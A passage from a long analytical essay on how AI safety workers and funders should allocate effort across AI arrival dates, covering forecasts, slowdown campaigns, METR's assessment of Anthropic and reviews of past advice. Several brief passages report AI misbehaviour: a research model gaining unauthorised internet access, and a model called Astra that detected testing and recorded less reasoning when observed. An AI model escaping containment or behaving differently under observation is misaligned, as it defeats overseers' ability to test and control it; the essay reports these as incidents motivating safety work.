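They then compare three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely develop transformative AI. Capabilities will probably rise very fast through better software, with no binding international agreement on transformative AI and little government spending on safety research. If it happens by the end of 2035, the United States will probably still lead, but China has a substantial chance of leading instead. Governments will have had years to get used to AI, and progress after automation will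 probably be slower. If it happens by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and people may be able to use human-level AI workers for some time before superintelligence arrives.

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated four probabilities for each date and multiplied them together. All four are conditional on there having been no AI takeover and none of the dangers in the rows above.

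| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving enough power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
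| Avoiding failures to reflect on values or to bargain over them | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both find 2035 the best of the three dates. Taylor's reasoning about the first row helps to explain why. If the United States gains a lead that no rival can resist, Taylor estimates that the risk of a coup there falls from about 22% in 2027 to 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, because AI progress is slower and people are better prepared. But the chance that China gains such a lead rises from 10% to 30% and then 50%, and Taylor thinks about half of those cases would end with very few people holding power. Arrival in 2035 therefore brings a moderate amount of danger from each.

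Dividing the 2035 value by the 2027 value gives 1.29 for Taylor (0.27 / 0.21) and 1.54 for MacAskill (0.068 / 0.044). Work aimed at 2027 is therefore the better choice only if it cuts takeover risk by 29–54% more than the same person's work aimed at 2035. On the published figures, work aimed at 2045 has to cut it by 58–93% more than work aimed at 2035. The 93% appears to reflect an arithmetic error, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting the error lowers the 93% to about 75% and does not change the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

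These ratios don't account for how likely each date is. Someone who thinks arrival around 2035 is twice as likely as arrival by 2027 should double them, so early work would have to reduce risk about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as later work to be preferable. Someone who thinks arrival by 2027 is twice as likely should halve them, and can prefer early work that reduces risk only about two-thirds to three-quarters as much.

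Forethought's advice differs between workers and funders because they face different shortages. If AI research becomes automated in 2027, too few people will understand the problem, so an experienced researcher or policymaker who can start immediately could plausibly beat the threshold. Money may be plentiful, partly because many donors hold shares in AI companies, but tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well until new organisations have had time to form. By 2035, funders would have had time to build those organisations and might also be able to hire many AI workers, so their leverage is probably greatest around then.

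Some work, such as preventing coups or helping societies reason better, improves the future only if there is no AI takeover. MacAskill and Taylor think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives late, because more people will have worked on preventing it and slower progress will give them more time to react. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% if AI arrives early and 90% if it arrives late. The same improvement is then worth 29% more in the late case (0.9 / 0.7). MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people who do such work focus on arrival dates like 2045.

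That recommendation has two weaknesses. First, today's AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, which may make it unusually easy to give them human values, and a later kind of AI might lack this advantage. Second, many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and they would probably have less influence if a government project or a Chinese company had taken the lead by 2045. Greenblatt considers this kind of work the best counterargument to his focus on early arrival, though he is not convinced that it deserves a large share of the effort or that its leverage is higher when AI arrives late.

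MacAskill and Taylor call the note rough research, think some of its simplifying assumptions are too strong, and describe several estimates as guesses that they cannot fully explain. MacAskill is especially unsure about the last of the four chances. Before the exercise, they had expected later dates to come out best because an early arrival seemed so chaotic, but they had not fully appreciated how much more influence China might have by those dates. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Their lesson from the exercise is to count the value of the future as well as the risk of takeover.

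The similar ratios are weaker support than they look, since the two authors worked together and share many of their reasons. A reader who disagrees with their view of China could rank 2035 and 2045 quite differently. The argument that later work protects a better future seems sound, but a threshold of 29–54% is too uncertain to decide a close case. It is precise enough for an experienced researcher who could do three times as much good in the early case, or for a student who could do a tenth as much.

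### Which dates suit company staff, officials, funders and students

Delaney finds the arguments for early dates slightly stronger overall, and suggests that the field should perhaps focus on the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. He admits that this is very simplistic, since in principle people should weigh their impact across all possible dates. Two people who accept this rule could still disagree about most slow projects if they use different forecasts. On Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, the 30% point comes in early 2029, which rules out most projects that take more than two years. On Ord's, it comes around the middle of 2033, which leaves enough time for a doctorate.

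Delaney thinks people in different positions should specialise in different timelines, even if they all believe the same forecast.

Staff at frontier AI companies should mostly prepare for early arrival. They know which systems are coming and can sometimes change how the company tests a model within weeks. They may lose this influence if they wait, because another company or a government project could be in the lead by 2035.

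**Officials in important government posts** are in a similar position. A political appointee in Washington can expect to leave in January 2029, so they can usefully prepare for 2035 mainly through laws and institutions that will outlast the administration. A junior civil servant who needs ten years to reach a senior post can contribute much more if advanced AI arrives late.

**Funders** have more reason to spread their money over several dates. Forethought's estimate points large funders towards 2035, but a grant that lets an experienced team start work next month is more like direct work and should be judged by its effect if transformative AI arrives early. Donors whose wealth is in AI companies will probably have the most money if today's leaders build transformative AI soon, when there is least time to spend it well. If transformative AI arrives later, those companies may have lost their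 lead or much of their value, so a donor who wants money available in 2035 should probably not keep all of it in such shares.

**Students** should generally give more weight to late arrival, and school pupils most of all. A 17-year-old can do very little about an AI that arrives in 2028, but could be an experienced researcher or official by 2040. This applies even to a student who thinks 2028 is the most likely year, as long as later dates have a reasonable chance. It applies much less to a doctoral student who is a few months from finishing and has an offer from a company's safety team. That student can soon do the same work as the company's staff, and should give early and late dates the same weight as they do.

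## What to do instead when only a year or a few years remain

Unlike the student with an offer from a company's safety team, most people who decide to prepare for early arrival have no obvious next step, because few projects take effect within a year. Nikola Jurkovic (2026) proposed some that could in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, published on 13 November, eight days after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. He puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He bases this partly on Greenblatt's observation that the present speedup arrives only around March 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario.

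Jurkovic infers that if the leading company fails to solve alignment along the way, avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. He thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are following plans that are unlikely to pay off that soon. He gives no count, and public data on grants and staff are too coarse to check the claim. He would have these people do one of three things:

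- persuade AI companies to pace or pause development without waiting for governments
- lobby in California for a law or executive order with the same effect
- lobby Congress or the Trump administration, if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens within six months

Jurkovic thinks technical researchers outside the companies should help make a pause possible by measuring AI progress, how far companies have automated their research, and how they divide their computing power. He also wants these researchers to work inside companies as embedded assessors, investigating incidents, misalignment and hidden capabilities, and company staff to give them all the access and time they need. He would keep some people on alignment and control, especially of the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence does come soon.

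Claire Zabel, who leads a team at Coefficient Giving that looks for projects that would help most if transformative AI came soon, has a similar list. She thinks most people should influence AI companies, influence policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly. Luisa Rodriguez relayed Zabel's views on the 80,000 Hours podcast in late November. Rodriguez's examples include testing models at METR or the UK AI Security Institute, pushing for state laws at Encode, and telling the public what the companies are doing at the Midas Project. She disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommended.

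Jurkovic wants almost all nontechnical effort to go into slowing AI down. Zabel's list also includes options for people who would rather make the next model safer, however soon it arrives.

### What a month's delay costs

Rodriguez also relays a calculation by Zabel. If only a year is left and switching to AI safety takes three months, nine useful months remain. Each month of hesitation uses up one ninth of them, or about 11%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

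| Time left | Length of switch | Useful months | Lost by waiting one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 weeks | 11.5 | 9% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 | 11% |
| 12 months | 8 months | 4 | 25% |
| 36 months | 3 months | 33 | 3% |

A policy researcher whose employer gives her a new project might need only two weeks to become useful. Eight months is a guess for an outsider, who would need one month to study, four to find a job and three to learn it. Rodriguez's colleagues who advise career changers say that the people they advise drop out reasonably often once they see how much effort the change takes. If a year remains and one in three succeeds, an outsider who needs three months to become useful can expect an average of three useful months rather than nine.

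This matters because Rodriguez is asking people to leave jobs in which they save children's lives. The calculation is much more persuasive for people who already work on AI safety, Jurkovic's main audience.

It also treats the one-year timeline as certain. Someone who gives a 50% chance that one year remains and a 50% chance that ten do can expect an average of 63 useful months after a three-month switch, and waiting a month reduces that by 1.6%. That person needs a further reason to hurry, such as a belief that the coming year offers more leverage than later ones.

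### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best recent example of quick outside work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four METR researchers analysed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. As Zvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting the data. METR sent the company a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR published the rest on 5 November.

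Eleven weeks is a very short payoff lag, but METR had spent much longer gaining access and trust. By 28 October 2025 it had finished reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, and the next month it set out a plan for periodic risk assessments with AI companies. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report*. In May it criticised Anthropic's case that the risks from automated research were low, partly because the company relied on a weak staff survey. The first of these reviews came 53 weeks before the November 2026 publication, and the assessment took about a fifth of that time.

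Some of that time was probably unnecessary, and Anthropic and METR began the process that led to the assessment only in 2026. But METR had spent years testing models for Anthropic and OpenAI. A new organisation that opens in January 2027 can't expect the same data by March, however good its staff are.

The assessment led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast dates five days later, and Mother Jones called the report the most influential new evidence behind the wave of alarm. Zvi thinks many of the people who changed their minds should have done so earlier, since Anthropic had itself estimated six weeks before the report that the speedup was at least 1.5 times. The size of the speedup is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when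 METR includes other companies' models.

It is less clear that the assessment changed what Anthropic does. In a companion review, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised new safety measures and a report by the company itself. His statement, which ETV Bharat reprinted, doesn't mention any decision that the findings changed.

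Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October, before the 11-week assessment came out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* connects this access to commitments from September, and McCandlish says the two projects are separate. METR's earlier reviews probably made granting access an easy choice, but the assessment was not the reason for it.

Quick work of this kind also depends on access that the company can still refuse, which could make assessors reluctant to publish the findings that matter most. METR takes no money from AI companies, but one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR now requires people who receive such offers to withdraw.

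### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

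These changes will outlast the pause, and the halt system could make a later slowdown quicker to carry out. But there is little sign that outside work caused them. OpenAI acted because of something its own model had done. Public pressure was unusually strong because Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned in protest 12 days before the pause began. That may have made OpenAI more willing to stop, but the company had already interrupted training once that summer.

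Rodriguez describes what seems to be that earlier pause in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. OpenAI found that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it knew someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they could not establish whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

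The testers delivered their results in time, but OpenAI had no obligation to act on them, so the release went ahead. For quick work aimed at a company, the chance that the company will respond may matter more than how soon the results arrive.

### Three routes to a slowdown

The same is true of Jurkovic's three routes, since each needs somebody else to agree. If the chance of AI arriving stays constant over the next year, the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies that a six-month plan is about 1.2 to 1.6 times as likely to be in time as a twelve-month one, so the twelve-month plan is the better choice if it is twice as likely to persuade its target. Speed would matter more for a plan that has to succeed before companies hand their research to AI, because that would happen sooner.

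**AI companies** can act without a legislative vote. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The employees asked for preparation rather than a slowdown now, which probably helps explain why so many signed.

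Individual employees can have an effect even faster. Coxon's resignation post got over 150 million views within three days, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Amodei called for a slowdown four days after it appeared. The timing suggests a connection, but Anthropic had already asked in June for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, as Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Speaking up can also be risky. 80,000 Hours reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees who were working to keep its models monitorable.

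The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call. That is encouraging, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Advocates can more easily win changes that a company can make alone without falling behind its rivals, such as access for assessors, than the aggressive pacing Jurkovic wants.

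Some critics think that people close to the companies should not lead this work. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have too many ties to the industry to restrain it, and are too willing to let AI systems take charge of the future. The objection is hard to dismiss, but campaigners with no ties to the companies would need time to learn who makes which decisions. They may be better than insiders at mobilising voters but worse at getting a training schedule changed next month.

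California looks like the most promising government. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the governor's recommendations would let the state cap the computing power that a company uses to have AI do AI research. Companies would also have to build shutdown systems that their own models cannot disable. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement could become possible as soon as next summer, so any limit has to be in place within three to six months, or nine at most.

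The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, so the nine months end in early September 2027. A bill that followed SB 53's calendar would take effect on 1 January 2028, almost four months too late. To take effect in time, it would need a much earlier vote and the two-thirds majority that lets a law start on signature. This is possible, because Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Officials would still need a way to measure how much computing power goes into automated research. This is one of Jurkovic's technical priorities, and a method finished in March would help a law passed in June.

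A law that came late could still be useful if AI took longer to arrive than expected, while a campaign that gets one company to postpone one training run has less lasting value.

Washington comes last because a veto is likely. Jurkovic would lobby there only after a much worse incident, so the chance that the plan works can't be higher than the chance of such an incident within six months. Smaller measures might not have to wait. Wiblin thinks some could get 70 to 90 Senate votes, and suggests requiring companies to protect their models from theft by China before they train more powerful ones.

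### Work that moves the date

Unlike other quick work, pacing gives slower projects more time. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China cooperate to pause frontier AI research for a couple of years while the industry works out how to develop it safely. Semafor's reviewer liked the plan's optimism about economic growth but thought it read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. He also found some of its methods for catching cheats far-fetched.

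Suppose development pauses from July 2027 to July 2029 and then resumes where it stopped. Any arrival date after July 2027 is delayed by two years. The table shows how this changes the chances of being in time. The Kokotajlo figures are interpolated between published ones, and the November forecast is extended at a constant rate of risk.

| Project | Kokotajlo, early 2026: no pause | With pause | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: no pause | With pause |
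|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law whose duties start in January 2029 | 72% | 86% | 14–46% | 55–79% |
| Recruit who becomes a supervisor by January 2031 | 55% | 72% | 2–21% | 14–46% |
| Doctorate that pays off in January 2033 | 37% | 55% | under 1% to 10% | 2–21% |

Under Kokotajlo's older distribution, the pause restores a fair amount of value to all three projects. Under the November forecast, it makes the law worthwhile again, but the doctorate is still unlikely to be worthwhile. The constant rate probably makes the later November figures too low, because if AI had not arrived by 2031, the forecasters would have been wrong about something. Even so, a two-year pause mostly helps projects that would otherwise finish too late by two years or less.

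The invented portfolio in the earlier worked example keeps 48% of its value on Kokotajlo's distribution without the pause and 62% with it. Raising the chance of such a pause by 1 percentage point would therefore increase the portfolio's expected value by about 0.3%. If returns were proportional to spending, that would be worth about $5 million to a field that spends $1.85 billion a year. This estimate excludes the main reason for a pause, which is to make AI safer.

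Slowing AI progress without pausing it could also help. If METR is right that progress has doubled in speed, returning to the old pace would spread 12 months of progress over 24. In Zabel's calculation, a person who needed three months to switch would then have 21 useful months instead of nine. If the true speedup is only 1.4 times, returning to the old pace would leave about 14 useful months.

These gains depend on progress actually stopping or slowing. If companies kept buying chips during a pause, they could catch up quickly afterwards, and the delay would be shorter than it looked. Security is another problem. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* relays Christiano's worry that if a company built very powerful AI and then held it back, thieves could steal the system or the techniques behind it. Christiano would therefore slow down now, while there is still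 time to build the security and governance that a harder stop would require. Someone who improves a company's security in 2027 could make a later pause workable, even if they never work on alignment.

### Measures meant to be worth having on any date

Many people doubt that anyone should slow AI down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI development would outweigh the costs, and they worry that governments would do it badly. They wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that usually favours faster technological progress. If pacing became necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous levels of automation and give any company that crossed one incentives to move resources from the riskiest research towards safety or wider use of existing AI.

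For now, they look for policies that would be worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless. In that case, a measure must impose little burden or bring clear benefits. It must also target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it must not slow the spread of existing AI, put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. The 23 measures that qualify cover transparency, government expertise, risk management, verification of agreements, resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy.

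However, a low-regret measure can still take a long time to put in place. A company could follow the first recommendation next month by publishing more about how far it has automated its research. The group would keep that voluntary, but it wants Congress to pass a law that requires disclosures about risk management and incidents and protects whistleblowers. Technology that lets rival countries check each other's compliance could take years to develop, as could defences that help society recover from AI-driven disruption.

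The list would therefore serve very well if AI arrives late, but only some of it would help if AI arrives early. A policy worker who expects AI by the end of 2027 should choose among the 23 items by how soon each could take effect, and would probably begin with voluntary disclosure and government expertise. Someone with Ord's forecast can give the slower items much more weight. They might also agree with Jurkovic on measuring automated research as a first project, since it helps to design a pause and to show whether one is needed.

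### Whether organisations can absorb the money

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to any of this. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. It approved the grant for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. But it says its impact is limited mainly by its own staff time, and a fast grant decision does little for someone with a one-year timeline if the new institute then takes a year to hire anyone.

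Far more money may come from employees of AI companies as those companies go public. In *The Flood*, Leicht thinks Washington is not ready for this money. Only a handful of advocacy organisations have the staff, connections and political action committees to spend it, and most share one strategy. He fears that donors will either give these groups more than they can use well, provoking a backlash, or give nothing. Heavy political spending by the industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI.

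Leicht's main example is the June draft of the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It offered outside audits and funding for CAISI in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that did not mention the bill's safety measures, and Leicht thinks other politicians will have learned to avoid similar compromises. He would like donors to fund groups with a wider range of views, so that a legislator who upsets one group can find support from another.

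Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and later events partly support the groups he criticises. They had bet that a better offer would come, and all three serious federal bills now leave stronger state laws in place. But none has passed, and half a year is a long time if these groups' supporters are right in their current forecasts. According to Transformer, senior House Democrats opposed the draft, so accepting it might not have produced a law any sooner.

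Grassroots organisers have the opposite complaint. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) considers their groups very underfunded and wants money to reach them within weeks. Gates used to do this work full time, and most of the groups in the post wrote their own descriptions, so the post is partly an appeal for funds. Both complaints could be correct if donors keep giving to the same few organisations. Gates also warns that it takes time to move money and turn it into results.

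New donors may be too late for a one-year plan. NDTV reported in early November that Anthropic planned to list its shares that month. If employees then had to wait six months to sell, as is common, their money would become available around May 2027. If a grant decision took two weeks and hiring took four months, new staff would start in October, with less than three months of the year left. An established team could use the money sooner by buying computing power or raising salaries to attract experienced people.

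Existing funders could shorten the wait by spending more of their reserves now and expecting new donors to pay for later years. But AI share prices could fall before the employees can sell, and organisations that had expanded in expectation of their money might then have to dismiss people in 2028.

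## How reallocation goes wrong, judged by past advice

People have been advising the AI safety field on whether to hurry since at least 2022, and some of that advice is old enough to check. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the advice was good. Suppose that in January 2025 someone had a project that would pay off in two years, and saw a 38% chance that AI would make it useless before then. The project's expected value was therefore 62% of its full value. Dropping it for immediate work worth 80% of that full value was a reasonable bet, though it lost because such AI did not arrive. If the immediate work was worth only 40%, switching was a bad decision and would have been even if such AI had arrived in 2026.

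The 38% is the chance that Kokotajlo's forecast gave to 2025 and 2026 together. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* took an older version of the forecast and rescaled it once 2024 was over, as Kokotajlo advises. A sceptic who gave those two years only 5% gave a 95% chance to what happened, compared with Kokotajlo's 62%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1. Rescaling again to exclude those two years raises Kokotajlo's 12% for 2027 to about 19%.

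### Advice from 2022

*Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, posted in May 2022, made the clearest case for patience. Its writer saw little existential risk from AI in the next 10 to 20 years because they expected companies to favour small models specialised for particular tasks, and expected industries to adopt them slowly. In a comment, the writer said that "the bulk of the field should feel safe investing" in infrastructure, movement building and other projects over 10 to 20 years, while a few researchers gambled on short timelines.

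The advice could still turn out well, since ten years from that post is May 2032. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gives about a 43% chance that AI arrives after then, and Ord's gives about 75%. The post's reasoning has held up less well, because companies went on to build general-purpose agents that work on their own for long periods. Commenters had warned of this at the time. One pointed out that several companies were openly trying to build AGI, and complained that the post offered a pleasant, plausible scenario as a reason not to worry. Another described a model that trains other models.

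Even so, many people who followed the advice probably did well, because most field-building produces results in less than ten years and the field was growing fast. The advice was bad mainly for projects that needed the full 20 years and for anyone who took "safe" literally.

In June, *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (Leong, 2022) argued the opposite, that the slowness of movement building is a reason to start at once. Leong imagined a local group that takes two years to develop good programmes and two more to expand, then runs for five. Its members then need five years to become capable researchers and do five years of research, so the whole sequence takes 19 years and ends in 2041.

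The 19 years cover the time until the group has done everything it will ever do, which is much longer than its payoff lag. On the same assumptions, someone who joined in the first month would be a capable researcher by mid-2027. One commenter thought even five years was too long an estimate, because they had the impression that many leading researchers did good work within about a year. Others replied that the crunch had already passed, and one of them expected that recruiting undergraduates would not matter at all if AGI was five years away. Those undergraduates have since had time to graduate and complete a fellowship. Leong's advice to start soon was good, but a reader who took the 19 years as a payoff lag would have given up on recruiting for no good reason.

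Another commenter suggested preparing good arguments in case a sudden advance caused public panic. That would have taken little effort in 2022 and been useful in November 2026.

*AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, December 2022) compared strategies for AGI arriving before and after 2030. For AGI before 2030, it gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effects, and recommended working on how AI companies govern themselves. It also leaned towards not publicising the risk, in case governments joined the race. One reason it gave for expecting little from governments was that a major shift in public opinion probably takes more than seven years.

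Opinion shifted in less than four years. By election day in November 2026, two-thirds of American voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The prediction about policy has held up better. No US law forces companies to isolate their best models during training, which was given as an example of a strong measure. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, but it made that change itself after an incident, which fits the advice to concentrate on companies.

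The post also recommended that funders accept more risk, such as by backing good founders now rather than waiting two years for ideal ones. A commenter objected that such gambles tend to look good only to people who are overconfident about when AGI will arrive. The commenter pointed out that moving a median forecast by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. In reply, simeon_c agreed that large funders should consider the whole distribution, but thought individuals needed a single year to aim for.

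### Jurkovic's plan for three years

Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024) assumed a median date of the end of 2027 for AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. It forecast that the US government would take control of the leading companies in late 2026, almost to the point of nationalising them. That has not happened. Jurkovic also expected political support for strict control to appear in 2025 or 2026, and worried that nobody would have a good plan ready. Support grew in 2026, and by December Congress had several bills, but none had become law.

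Most of the advice required little sacrifice. One recommendation was to try applying to an AI company straight away instead of first spending a year at an unimportant company to become employable. Another was for researchers outside AI companies to multiply a project's importance by the chance that a company would use it. People were also advised to plan year by year, look after their health, and avoid drugs and debts that could disqualify them from a security clearance.

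By February 2026 Jurkovic had moved his median to the end of 2029, but he said the recommendations still held. In November he moved it back to the end of 2027, according to a note on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. A reader who dropped the plan in February and resumed it in November would have lost nine months. The weakest part of the plan was Jurkovic's view that outsiders would have little leverage without money, connections or expertise. His main reason for changing his forecast in November was METR's report, which was the work of outsiders.

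### Lintz's recommendations two years on

In January 2025, Lintz argued that shorter timelines and Donald Trump's return to office had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. Two years later, Lintz's recommendations have a mixed record.

Lintz advised **discounting plans that take several years**, such as one that relies on extremely strong security for AI models when that security is five or more years away. Lintz had timelines of under four years in mind, so nobody can tell before January 2029 whether the advice was right. A two-year project that began when Lintz was writing will finish next month, apparently in time. But forecasts have since moved towards Lintz's view, and a five-year project still looks risky.

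The advice to expect little from national legislation was right for anyone who wanted a federal law by 2026, since Congress has passed nothing like a national SB 1047. It was worse advice for people who draft laws, because three serious bills are now before Congress and a lawyer who spent 2025 writing and testing definitions would have had definitions ready for them. Scott Wiener, the architect of California's AI law, will also be in the House from January.

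Lintz advised spending less effort on the American left because appealing to it seemed less likely to work in the near term. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Some in the party see the result as a mandate to act against the technology industry, and one senator promised the companies a flood of subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

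Lintz had given Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House and a 20% chance of winning the Senate, and warned against alienating them. Concentrating on Republicans was reasonable for a lobbyist who needed a decision in 2025. But it was a poor choice for someone deciding which relationships to build over two years, because even by Lintz's odds the House was more likely than not to change hands.

Lintz advised people to take jobs at leading AI companies, expecting those companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer and leave outsiders with little to contribute. A commenter disagreed at the time, saying that open models had come closer to the best ones and that researchers inside companies mostly seemed worse placed to do research. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives the commenter some support. It grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds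 that the essay was most clearly wrong in expecting open models to fade.

METR could see Anthropic's unreleased models only with the company's cooperation, so insiders do have an advantage. The recommendation was good for people who could influence a company's decisions. It was too pessimistic about everyone else, because outsiders can test methods on open models and sometimes get access to closed ones.

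**Putting more into communications** looks like Lintz's best recommendation, since the public did become much more worried. But it is hard to credit the campaigns with that change. NDTV Profit links the growing concern to data centres and a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also emphasises opposition to data centres. Voters who oppose data centres may not support limits on automated AI research.

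The election results don't show how much the campaigns helped either. Public First, which favours stricter regulation, backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, backed 48, and 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats. The industry side lost its biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First spent $15 million on a New York primary candidate who lost in June.

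A short timeline does not determine a strategy by itself. Lintz and simeon_c both wrote for people who expected AI soon, but Lintz wanted mass communications while simeon_c leaned towards keeping quiet.

### Mistakes made in a hurry

One of the most common mistakes is to drop a good project for a faster but worse one. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) describes people who abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something quicker. Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, was thinking of supporters who wanted to replace protests with attempts to go viral online.

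A hypothetical project would do 1 unit of good in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 3 in 2029. Its leader drops it in January 2027, searches for six months, and finds a project that does 1.5 units a year.

| AI arrives at the end of | Total good if the leader stays | Total good if the leader switches |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2028 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 2029 | 6 | 3.75 |

The new project never catches up, even if AI arrives at the end of 2027. It would have to do 2 units a year to catch up by then. Two warning signs are that someone wants to leave a project before they can name its replacement, and that they count only what a project achieves at its peak. For example, some people told Elmore that a doctorate was obviously ruled out, which assumes that a doctoral student can do nothing useful before graduating.

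Some plans also have no fallback if AGI doesn't arrive by the expected date. A commenter on Jurkovic's post mentioned an argument that people who expect AGI soon should borrow money from banks. The loan would still be due if AGI came late, and Jurkovic advised people in AI safety to stay out of debt. A plan that doesn't cover the year after the expected arrival probably has this problem. Research can have a fallback. *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage* notes that work aimed at an early arrival also builds a research community that can turn to other problems later.

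People can lose credibility when a date they forecast passes, or merely when they revise it. In January 2026 the Guardian reported in a headline that a leading AI expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded to this and similar articles in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Several newspapers had compared the most likely year in the group's old forecast with a median-based prediction from its new model, but the group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. If other people keep repeating one year from a forecast without its range, the forecaster should correct them before that year arrives.

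Critics can also dismiss a forecast too early. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* put progress at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario, so anyone who had declared the scenario refuted in the winter would have had to reconsider.

Haste also wears people out. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* warns that urgency combined with a feeling of powerlessness is likely to cause burnout, and advises leaders to take visible breaks and organise social events unrelated to AI. Jurkovic likewise thought a three-year plan called for much the same habits as a ten-year one. Exhausted organisers may let a programme close, and restarting it is much harder than handing it over. Early signs are that only one person knows the passwords,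 nobody has time to write anything down, and interested students can't find out how to take over.

### Keeping a slow plan because it is familiar

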